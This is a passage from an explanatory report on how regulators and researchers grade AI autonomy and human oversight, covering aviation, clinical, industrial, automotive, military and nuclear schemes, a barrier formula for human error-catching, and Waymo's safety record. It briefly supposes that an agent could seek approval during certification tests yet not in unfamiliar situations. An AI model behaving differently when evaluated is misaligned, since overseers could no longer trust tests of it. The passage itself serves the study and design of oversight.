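Some pilots object to that idea. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that appear to give AI even limited operational authority. The association would presumably reject 2B, where the user has only partial authority. The dispute may not affect cockpits for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects to approve no level 2 or 3A systems before 2035.

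### One grade for each task

Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that summarises test results, drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign, and sends appointment reminders by itself. EASA's method would give the whole system one level, based on its most autonomous task. That task is sending reminders, which is probably the least dangerous of the three.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes grading each combination of task and action separately on a five-level scale, within the workflow where the hospital uses it.

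| Level | Liu and Liu's name | The hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Summarises test results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a drug |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Drafts a prescription, which goes out once the doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends reminders within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts a patient's treatment over time |

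The hospital examples only illustrate the levels. A team assigns a level by answering two questions: does the AI have authority to carry out an action, and does a person authorise that action for the particular patient? The team also records how strongly the AI influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach, and whether its scope can change, but these details don't affect the level.

EASA's rules leave unclear how to grade an AI that prepares an action ready to carry out but needs a person's approval. The boundary between A1 and A2 places such an AI at A2, above the advisory level. A doctor who receives only a recommendation has to write the prescription, whereas one who receives a finished prescription can approve it with one click. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3 the AI acts without such approval.

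Liu and Liu also want hospitals to withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. For example, if the reminder system loses access to the appointment calendar, a hospital could require a receptionist to approve each message. To do this, the hospital would keep a record of what the AI may do and under which conditions, and a safety case that links each permission to evidence from that hospital.

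Grading each task separately shows a designer where to put approval steps, and it keeps the grade for reminders from determining how the hospital treats prescriptions. It also creates more work, and a team could miss a danger that arises between tasks. For example, a wrong summary at A0 might lead the doctor to approve a wrong prescription at A2. EASA's single grade is cruder, but a developer can't lower it by dividing the system into harmless-looking pieces. A hospital could use both methods and hold software shared by all the tasks to the standard for the highest grade.

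### Capability first, permission second

EASA and Liu and Liu both grade the role a system will have, while ExxonMobil's method, which Zheng and colleagues describe, helps a team choose that role. The team first grades the system's capability from C1 to C5. Each capability level limits how much autonomy the system may have, on a scale from A1 to A5 (different from Liu and Liu's A levels). A forecasting tool that only runs a statistical model is at C1. If it also weighs market sentiment and reasons about the result, it is at C2 and may give advice.

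The team then considers whether the risk at the maximum level is acceptable, based on the possible harm, whether anyone can undo the system's actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, the team tries a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, ExxonMobil should redesign the system before using it.

An AI agent that can plan and complete a long programming job is at C4, which allows at most A4. At A4 nobody approves individual steps. That might be too risky if the agent could delete customer records, so the team would consider A3, where a person has to approve an action unless someone can reverse it or limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored source code as reversible, because programmers can restore the earlier version, but not a command to a chemical plant.

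When the right level is unclear, EASA tells developers to choose the higher one, while ExxonMobil chooses the lower one. EASA's level describes the system, and a higher level brings more scrutiny. ExxonMobil's level sets how much the system is allowed to do, so a lower level gives it less freedom. A team that applied EASA's rule to ExxonMobil's scale would give systems more freedom when it was unsure how to grade them.

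ExxonMobil's method also keeps better software from gaining more freedom automatically. When a developer replaces a model with a stronger one, the capability grade may rise, but the permission stays the same until someone reviews the risk. The method relies heavily on judging whether the risk is acceptable, and Zheng and colleagues leave that judgment to each company's existing risk assessment process. ExxonMobil has used its own for two years, with questionnaires and trained advisers. A company without such a process would have to build one first.

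### When other risks outweigh the autonomy level

Some methods also grade other risks, which limits the damage if a team chooses the wrong autonomy level. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) ask the user to choose one of Feng and colleagues' five levels for an AI agent. The user then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether people can reverse its actions, how sensitive its data is and how many people it could harm.

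An agent is high-risk if it is at level 5 or scores 3 on any dimension. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low-risk if every score is 1. A group of agents has the same risk tier as its riskiest member. High-risk agents need stricter controls, such as third-party validation.

The average never changes the result, although it is meant to help separate low from medium risk. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or 3, and that score already makes the agent medium-risk or high-risk. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on the highest score, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that averaging should not hide a serious risk.

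A team therefore gains little by understating only the autonomy level. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 for that authority, which makes it high-risk even if the team says a person directs everything it does. The disadvantage is that the top tier could become crowded. Long-term memory also scores 3, so a simple assistant that remembers its users from month to month is in the same tier as an agent that controls a fleet of other agents. A company with hundreds of assistants would need another way to decide which to examine first.

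### How the law can limit the grade

The law may also rule out the level a team wants. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act lets the oversight vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and it sets no maximum autonomy level. A system that acts by itself can comply if a person can follow what it is doing and intervene. Compliance would be difficult at EASA's level 3B, where the system has no user to intervene.

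Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The developer therefore has to include a checkpoint for this confirmation, however accurate the model is.

Article 14 applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act requires the EU to take the duties for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA proposed NPA 2025-07 in response. According to mefby, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight is easier to justify because it keeps a person available. Delegated oversight relies on a second machine, while Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons". Even if people design that machine and set its limits, as EASA might reply, nobody could stop the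 aircraft's AI during a flight under delegated oversight, and Article 14 lists that ability.

The EU has delayed these duties. They were due to apply from August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some AI in critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed moving these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. In May 2026 the Commission agreed in principle to a substantial delay, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Teams designing a medical device or a control system now may still be selling it in 2028, so they already have reason to plan for human oversight.

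### Tesla and the maker's intent

Carmakers grade their own systems under SAE's scale. The 2021 edition states that a level reflects what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, and that nobody can determine it by measurement alone. A prototype level 4 system is therefore still level 4 when a test driver supervises it on public roads.

A system's grade can depend heavily on its maker's stated intent, as it did with Tesla's software for city streets. In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers an early version that could steer, turn and stop at traffic lights. Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was at level 2 because the software could not recognise or respond to some hazards, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, so the driver remained responsible for watching the road. It expected this to stay largely the same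 in the version it released to all customers.

The level had legal consequences. California requires a permit to test vehicles at level 3 or above, but not to test a level 2 feature. Companies with a permit have to report collisions and the times a test driver takes over.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, disputed Tesla's grade in 2021. Tesla was selling the software as "Full Self-Driving," and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly promised cars that would need no driver. Widen and Koopman argued that Tesla was therefore developing a level 4 system and using its customers as test drivers. In January 2022 the department told Tesla it was reconsidering whether its testing rules should cover the feature. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name in 2024.

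Tesla judged the design intent by the software its customers had, which needed an attentive driver, while its critics judged it by the product that Tesla said the software would become. SAE's rule for prototypes favours the critics if the early version was a test of that later product, and Tesla if it was a finished driver-assistance feature that might improve. Tesla's list of hazards doesn't show which it was, because an unfinished level 4 system would have the same weaknesses.

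Design documents would be better evidence than advertising or a letter to a regulator. If engineers intend a system to be level 2, their concept of operations should make the driver responsible for watching the road, and their early plans should include a way to check that the driver is doing it. If the plans treat the driver as a temporary safety measure, they support the critics' view. EASA's procedure produces such documents before the company chooses a level, though the company still writes them.

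### Checking a grade from outside

An independent body could test the system instead of relying on the maker. Feng and colleagues propose this for AI agents, in the form of autonomy certificates. An agent's level is easier to test than a carmaker's intent because an evaluator can observe how often the agent stops for its user and whether it waits for approval before an important action. But the evaluator can try only some of the situations the agent will meet, and an agent that asked for approval in every test might not ask in an unfamiliar situation.

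A team can also grade an agent by inspecting its code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores the code that connects a model to its tools and user, based on the agent's possible impact and the oversight it receives. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building agents. The team doesn't have to run the agent, which saves money and avoids the risk of a harmful action during a test. It can find that an agent is able to delete files without approval, even if the agent never does so in a demonstration. It still wouldn't know from the code whether a user who receives fifty approval requests a day reads any of them.

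Both checks are of limited use if two inspectors would give the same system different levels, and there is little evidence on how often that happens. One of Zheng and colleagues' design principles is that different reviewers should reach consistent conclusions about similar systems. Liu and Liu acknowledge that independent researchers still need to measure agreement on the clinical scale. Porter and colleagues tested INSYTE for usability, not for agreement between reviewers. Kim and colleagues disagree with SAE about lane-keeping assistance, which suggests that even specialists can differ about a common feature.

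A study of agreement between reviewers would need to correct for matches expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers grade the same 20 tools, and each puts 18 at level 1 and two at level 2, but they choose different tools for level 2. They agree on 16 of the 20 tools, or 80%, but on none that need the stricter treatment. If they had assigned the same numbers of grades at random, they would be expected to agree on about 82% of the tools (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

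A design team can run a small version of this test by asking two people to grade the system separately from the same concept of operations. If one chooses 1B and the other 2A, they probably have different ideas of what the user will do, and the team can resolve the difference before building the software.

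## What limited human control does to risk

A team that has graded human control over a system knows who is supposed to catch its errors. How much the risk changes when that person loses control depends on how many errors they would have stopped. One way to work this out is to treat the person as a barrier, meaning anything that stops an error from becoming harm, such as a hard limit on the system's outputs or a backup controller. The team can then ask what it would take to replace the person.

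### The person as a barrier

A short formula gives the idea. It is only an illustration, not a method that regulators prescribe.

harmful errors per day = demands × error rate × (1 − d)

Demands are the number of outputs the system has to produce each day. The error rate is the share of those outputs that would cause harm if nobody intervened. The last quantity, d, is the chance that a person notices an error, has time to act and corrects it.

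Take the hospital AI that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign. If it drafts 1,000 a day and gets 1 in 1,000 dangerously wrong, it produces one dangerous draft a day. If the doctors stop 90% of these, d is 0.9 and a dangerous prescription reaches a patient about once every ten days:

1,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 per day

Now the hospital lets the AI send prescriptions by itself. The software is the same, but d is 0, so a dangerous prescription reaches a patient every day. To return to one every ten days, the developers have to cut the error rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, or add another barrier that stops 90% of the errors. That barrier could be a program that compares each dose with safe limits.

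A barrier that stops dangerous errors is usually easier to test than the AI's error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous error, the hospital needs about 3,000 test drafts in a row without one. For 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. But to be 95% confident that a barrier stops at least 90% of dangerous errors, it needs only 29 drafts that contain one, provided the barrier stops them all. A barrier that stopped exactly 90% would have less than a 5% chance of doing so (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The errors in those 29 drafts have to resemble the ones the AI makes in service, which is difficult to arrange for a system that nobody has used yet.

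How hard the person is to replace depends on d.

| Chance that a person stops an error (d) | Dangerous prescriptions reaching patients in 100 days | Cut in error rate needed to remove the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100-fold |

A team that assumes d is 0.99 when it is really 0.5 will have 50 times as many dangerous prescriptions as it planned for. This mistake is easy to make because d is the product of three chances. If a doctor notices 97% of errors, has time to deal with 97% of those, and corrects 97% of the ones there is time for, the doctor stops only 91% of errors. If the doctor has enough time in only half the cases, d can't be higher than 0.5, however alert the doctor is. Experiments with real users are a better guide to d than the designers' expectations.

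The formula counts every harmful error equally, though one might cause a rash and another a death. It leaves out errors that people add, such as when a doctor changes a correct draft. It also treats d as fixed, but a doctor who rarely sees a mistake may check less carefully. In that case, cutting the error rate tenfold would reduce the harm by less than tenfold.

### Barriers that fail together

If the hospital keeps the doctor and adds the dose checker, it has two barriers that each stop 90% of errors. Together they let through 1% of errors only if the checker also stops 90% of the errors the doctor misses. In that case, a dangerous prescription would reach a patient once every 100 days.

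The multiplication works only if the checker is as good at catching the errors the doctor misses as it is at catching errors in general. Suppose 90% of the dangerous drafts contain a wrong dose, and the other 10% conflict with an allergy that is missing from the patient's record. The doctor and the checker both catch every wrong dose, but both miss the allergy because they rely on the same record. Together they stop 90% of the dangerous drafts, the same share as either would alone. A dangerous prescription therefore gets through every ten days, instead of every 100 days as the hospital expects.

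Most real pairs of barriers probably fall in between. If the checker catches half of what the doctor misses, 5% of errors get through, or one dangerous prescription every 20 days. The hospital can estimate the checker's catch rate by testing it on errors doctors have already missed, instead of on a general sample.

A barrier can share weaknesses with the AI as well as with other barriers. A second copy of the AI's model will tend to approve the AI's mistakes, and so will an operator who sees the reactor only through the AI's display.

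Errors can also occur at several sites at once. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that installing the same AI at multiple reactors could lead to common-cause failure, in which one fault affects several systems. A person who misreads an instrument affects only their own plant, but every copy of a model may respond wrongly to the same unusual reading. The regulators' long-standing answer is to have several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on just one.

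### Cars: can the driver avoid the harm?

Car engineers already use a rough version of d. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for dangerous faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure), and whether the driver or someone else on the road could avoid the harm (controllability). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

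In terms of the formula, the engineers supply the demands, the human barrier and the consequences, and the standard specifies how reliable the equipment has to be. The table below shows the result for hazards with the highest severity and exposure.

| Controllability class | Rough meaning | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm | B |
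| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% could | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% could | D |

A fault could make a car drift out of its lane at motorway speed. If the driver has to watch the road with both hands on the wheel, engineers might rate the fault C1, because almost anyone in that position would steer back. If the design lets the driver read a book, the same drift is probably C3. The speed, the fault and the possible injuries are the same in both cases, but the steering system in the second has to meet level D instead of level B.

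At level D, the target for random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours, compared with one in 10 million at level B. Level D also calls for more thorough software testing. A manufacturer can instead split a level D requirement between two level B parts, but only if it can show that the parts are sufficiently independent. Similarly, the hospital can use a better model or add a second barrier, but the second option requires showing that the barrier is sufficiently independent of the model.

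The stricter hardware target may not fully compensate for the loss of driver control. At C1, no more than 1% of people fail to avoid the harm, while at C3 more than 10% fail, and possibly all do. People therefore fail to prevent harm from at least ten times as many faults, and perhaps a hundred times as many, but the hardware target becomes only ten times stricter. The classes are too broad for engineers to treat the integrity level as an exact calculation.

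Controllability ratings also depend on a prediction of how drivers will behave, because engineers assign them early, often before anyone has driven the car. A generous rating makes the equipment cheaper to develop, so a team that assumes an attentive driver lowers its own costs.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but an AI model can also cause a crash when every component is working as intended, for example by mistaking a white lorry for the sky. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this type.

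### Military software: how much control does it have?

The error rate of software is hard to estimate. Engineers can test thousands of identical valves and count the failures, but most software is written for one application and has no comparable record. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, therefore replaces the probability of a software failure with the degree of control the software has over hardware.

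Engineers choose one of five software control categories, paraphrased here.

| Category | What the software does | What can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause an accident | No planned way to detect the error and intervene safely |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Independent safety mechanisms with time to intervene, or the operator's prompt action |
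| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator | No operator action is necessary to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware and supplies no such information | Not applicable |

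Software that only shows information can still be in category 2. If a display has to warn a pilot to pull up, a late or missing warning lets the aircraft hit the ground, so the display has much of the responsibility of a controller.

Human approval isn't enough for category 3 either. Even if a person must complete the software's command, the system also needs redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. An operator who presses "approve" after reading only the software's own explanation adds little independence.

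The engineers then combine the category with the severity of the worst credible accident. A catastrophic accident could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave a person partially disabled, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cost at least $100,000 or cause injuries that lead to lost working days, and anything smaller is negligible. Each class also has environmental criteria.

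The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines what the standard calls the level of rigor, or how thoroughly the team must analyse and test the software.

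| Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design, and do in-depth safety testing |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture, and do in-depth safety testing |
| 4 | Do safety testing |
| 5 | No safety work, once safety engineers have confirmed the category |

The power company could use this matrix for its control-room AI, even though the standard is military. As an adviser, the AI might be in category 3 if the operator has separate instruments and the reactor has its own protection system. A reactor accident could be catastrophic, so the index is 2. If the AI becomes a controller, and an independent device has time to block a bad command, it moves to category 2. The index then changes from 2 to 1, and the company has to analyse the code as well.

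A controller with no independent device is in category 1, but its index for catastrophic accidents is also 1, so adding the device doesn't reduce the analysis the company has to do for those accidents. The device still makes the reactor safer. The index doesn't reflect this because the matrix sets how carefully to examine the software, not how large the risk is. *MIL-STD-882E* states this distinction explicitly because the matrix looks much like the standard's separate table for assessing risk.

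If a team leaves the tasks for index 1 incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. If the tasks for index 2 are incomplete, the recorded risk is serious, one step below high.

When the standard came out, Robert Smith, a safety engineer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, explained in *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) that engineers start with an identified hazard and then find how much control the software has over it. One program can therefore have several categories. The control-room AI might be in category 2 for reactor power and category 4 for a reminder about routine paperwork.

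Teams also use the categories early in the design. Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for military buyers and their contractors, places the assignment of the index in the requirements and preliminary design phases. The buyer has to plan for the safety work even earlier, before asking for bids, because a contractor can't price work that isn't in the contract. Changing a category late in the project could therefore mean renegotiating the contract as well as repeating the analysis.

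Measures that depend on human attention rank low on the standard's list of ways to reduce risk. The first choice is to remove the hazard, then to change the design to reduce it, then to add engineered safety features. Warnings come fourth, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. A team should avoid relying on the last group alone if an accident could be critical or catastrophic. An operator with a rulebook is therefore a weak safeguard under this ranking, even if the rulebook tells the operator to intervene.

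The method remains in official use. Its latest version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one American test centre, still uses the five control categories, which it labels A to E. The test centre is stricter about the results and treats a serious risk as a high one.

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says the standard gives too little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car standard. Index 1, the most demanding, also adds less assurance for a neural network than for conventional software. The extra work it requires is code analysis, but a neural network's behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learned from data. Engineers could review every line of the program that runs the network and still not know how it will respond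 to an unusual input.

### Nuclear plants: is there time to check?

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US use a simpler, two-by-two chart. One axis is the AI's level of autonomy, from systems that inform people's decisions to systems that operate with little or no oversight. The other is how much a failure would matter to safety or security.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI operates, with people supervising or absent |
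|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |
| Failure has minimal or no effect | Region one | Region two |

A failure is equally serious in regions three and four, but in region three someone can verify the AI's output before it affects the plant. An AI that helps engineers design a safety system is in region three because they can spend weeks checking its calculations. An AI that continuously adjusts a reactor's controls is in region four because its adjustments take effect before anyone can check them.

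It may be technically possible to check a region four system's output too, but not within a reasonable time. An operator who needs three minutes to compare a recommended power change with other instruments can easily check one recommendation an hour, but not a controller that issues a command every second. In the formula, d falls almost to zero for individual commands, even though the operator's knowledge and motivation to prevent an accident haven't changed. A region four plant therefore needs either an AI that works properly or sturdier components that limit the damage when it doesn't.

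A team should estimate directly how much time the operator has to verify a recommendation, instead of inferring it from the system being called an "adviser". An AI might recommend an emergency action and give the operator ten seconds to accept or refuse it. The operator formally makes the decision, which suggests region three. But the operator can't verify the recommendation in time, which is characteristic of region four. The military standard similarly puts urgent displays in category 2.

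Having time to check the AI's conclusions is not enough to make region three safe. An AI might wrongly conclude that a safety valve needs no maintenance, and an engineer might agree. The mistake would have no effect until the plant needed the valve, perhaps years later. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call for a robust verification process in region three because an undetected error could seriously affect safety.

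Even the lower half of the chart can be misleading. The regulators give the example of an AI that reduces maintenance on a plant's turbine, which is not a reactor safety system. If the AI cuts too much, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often. The reactor then has to shut down too, so its safety systems have to work more often than their designers wanted. In the formula, the AI has increased the demands on another system's barriers, and a team that looked only at the AI's own errors would miss that risk. Each maintenance decision might also look harmless to the person approving it.

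The regulators' chart mainly helps a design team see whether to work next on making a check thorough (region three) or on managing without one (region four). The regulators do not claim that the chart can quantify risk. It gives no probability of failure and no boundary in seconds between enough time and too little.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

These methods all require more safety work as people lose control. It is easy to generalize from this that more autonomous systems are riskier. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) do so in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that risks increase as users give an AI agent more control and that developers should stop short of full autonomy.

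Mitchell and colleagues, all at the AI company Hugging Face, collected descriptions of AI agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and research. They identified 14 values agents could help or harm, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered what would happen to each as autonomy increased. They concluded that the risk rises for nine. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, greater autonomy brings both risks and benefits.

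Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy by reasoning about how harm could occur. They did not count accidents at different autonomy levels. Their reasoning is often persuasive, since an agent with access to a bank account can empty it, and an early mistake can spread through a long series of steps. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) later cited the rise in risk as something they had "observed", which makes it sound more like an experimental finding than it was.

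Mitchell and colleagues also cite a case from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The case is good evidence that a person can be a valuable safeguard. People were able to catch this mistake because they had other sources of information and enough time to consult them.

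Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles this way. The company calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Waymo (2026) estimates that its vehicles were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo vehicles, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The Waymo count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

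The company has an interest in the result, but independent evidence is consistent with it. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

A highly autonomous system can be safer than the human-controlled one it replaces. In the barrier formula, removing the driver reduces d, but harm still falls if the error rate drops enough to offset this. Automation can also protect people by keeping them away from danger. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI that handles radioactive material inside a sealed box so that workers receive less radiation. Mitchell and colleagues likewise accept that robots could spare people from defusing bombs.

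Waymo's figures compare driverless cars with human drivers, so they don't show how removing human control from a particular system changes its risk. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the same driverless car with and without an attentive person ready to take over. If such a person could have prevented half of the 185 crashes, removing that person doubled the number of injury crashes, even though the driverless cars still did far better than ordinary drivers.

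The figures also do not test the main recommendation of Mitchell and colleagues, who define a "fully autonomous" agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous on SAE's scale but need not have that ability, so its safety record provides little evidence about an agent that could rewrite its own restrictions.

Averages can also hide a dangerous situation. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, a motorway, near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Nobody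 was hurt and the cars hit nothing in the closure, but the department was concerned about workers in places the cars repeatedly entered.

Waymo's crash comparison could not have revealed this problem. In an edition from earlier in 2026, Waymo used human crash rates on surface streets, not freeways, as its benchmark. The company had offered freeway trips to passengers in California only since November 2025, so relatively few of the 270 million miles come from that service. Crash counts also leave out cases where a car enters a closed lane without hitting anyone. In July, Quartz (2026) reported a related criticism that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Those maps can become wrong overnight when construction changes a road.

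Cars with the same software, like the three that entered the closure, are likely to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions. If three human drivers made the same mistake on the same day, it would be partly a coincidence, or the road signs would be at fault. Correcting the software could fix every car at once, but the department found that the cars kept entering construction zones even after similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective work.

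Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua two further reasons for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by cars that differ from today's. The cars also have more human help than it appears, because remote staff can step in when a car has a problem. That help is mainly useful when someone recognises the problem in time, which may not happen when a car drives into a closed lane without hesitating.

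The evidence supports only the narrower claim that removing a person who would have stopped some errors increases risk if everything else stays the same. But designers rarely keep everything else the same, and a system with a low enough error rate or strong enough barriers can be safer with nobody at the controls. Whether it is safer has to be established for each operational domain. Waymo, for example, had different results on city streets and freeways. After the ban, it stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

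## Whether people can intervene as the design assumes

Waymo relies on the specialists in its freeway test cars to catch what the software misses. Any autonomy level that makes someone a supervisor, an approver or a fallback similarly depends on an assumption about how many errors that person will stop (d in the barrier formula). Researchers have tested such assumptions for decades in industrial control and driving, and more recently with AI agents.

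### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a chemical plant or a cockpit, the operator usually watches the machine and takes over when something unusual happens. Unusual conditions demand more skill than ordinary ones, but an operator who only watches gets less practice than one who runs the plant by hand. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator who could once move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, may make it swing back and forth around the target as a beginner does.

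Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation, and to act quickly they must rely on very little information.

Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

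The paper draws on earlier studies to make an argument about process plants, and it doesn't estimate how much worse operators become. It does warn that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they gained from running it by hand, but their successors won't. A trial with today's experts could therefore overestimate d for the people supervising the system in ten years.

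### Experiments in which the automation fails

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for Bainbridge's trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the degrees from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two orders matched. The resulting correlation can range from −1, if more automation always went with a lower result, to 1, if it always went with a higher one.

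| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance during normal operation and worse performance after a failure. The results for workload and situation awareness are less certain. The drop in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, showed no difference in four, and improved in two.

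Because they come from rankings, the correlations can't tell a designer how much performance will drop, only how consistently it does.

The trade-off looked strongest where the automation went from analysing information to helping choose an action. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured how people coped after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both.

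If the boundary is real, the nuclear control-room adviser crosses it by recommending a change. A display that only interpreted the plant's readings would leave the choice of action to the operator and might keep the operator better prepared. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment consistent with this, in which a computer found and identified targets for pilots. Pilots who kept the final decision to release a weapon responded faster in a monitoring task than pilots whose system was fully automated.

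Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings predict behaviour in complex workplaces and would prefer to build design principles from observation. The participants in the experiments support their caution, since only three of the 18 experiments used experts and most of the others used students. The meta-analysis gives a team good reason to test how its own operators cope with a failure, but it doesn't supply a value of d to use instead.

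### How long drivers need to take over

A manufacturer of a level 3 car must decide how much warning to give a driver who may be reading. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers on this question. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's alert to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The table gives some of the results from the review.

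| Driver and situation | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Younger, on the phone, medium traffic, urgent | 3.70 | 0.97 |
| Younger, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 | 1.84 |

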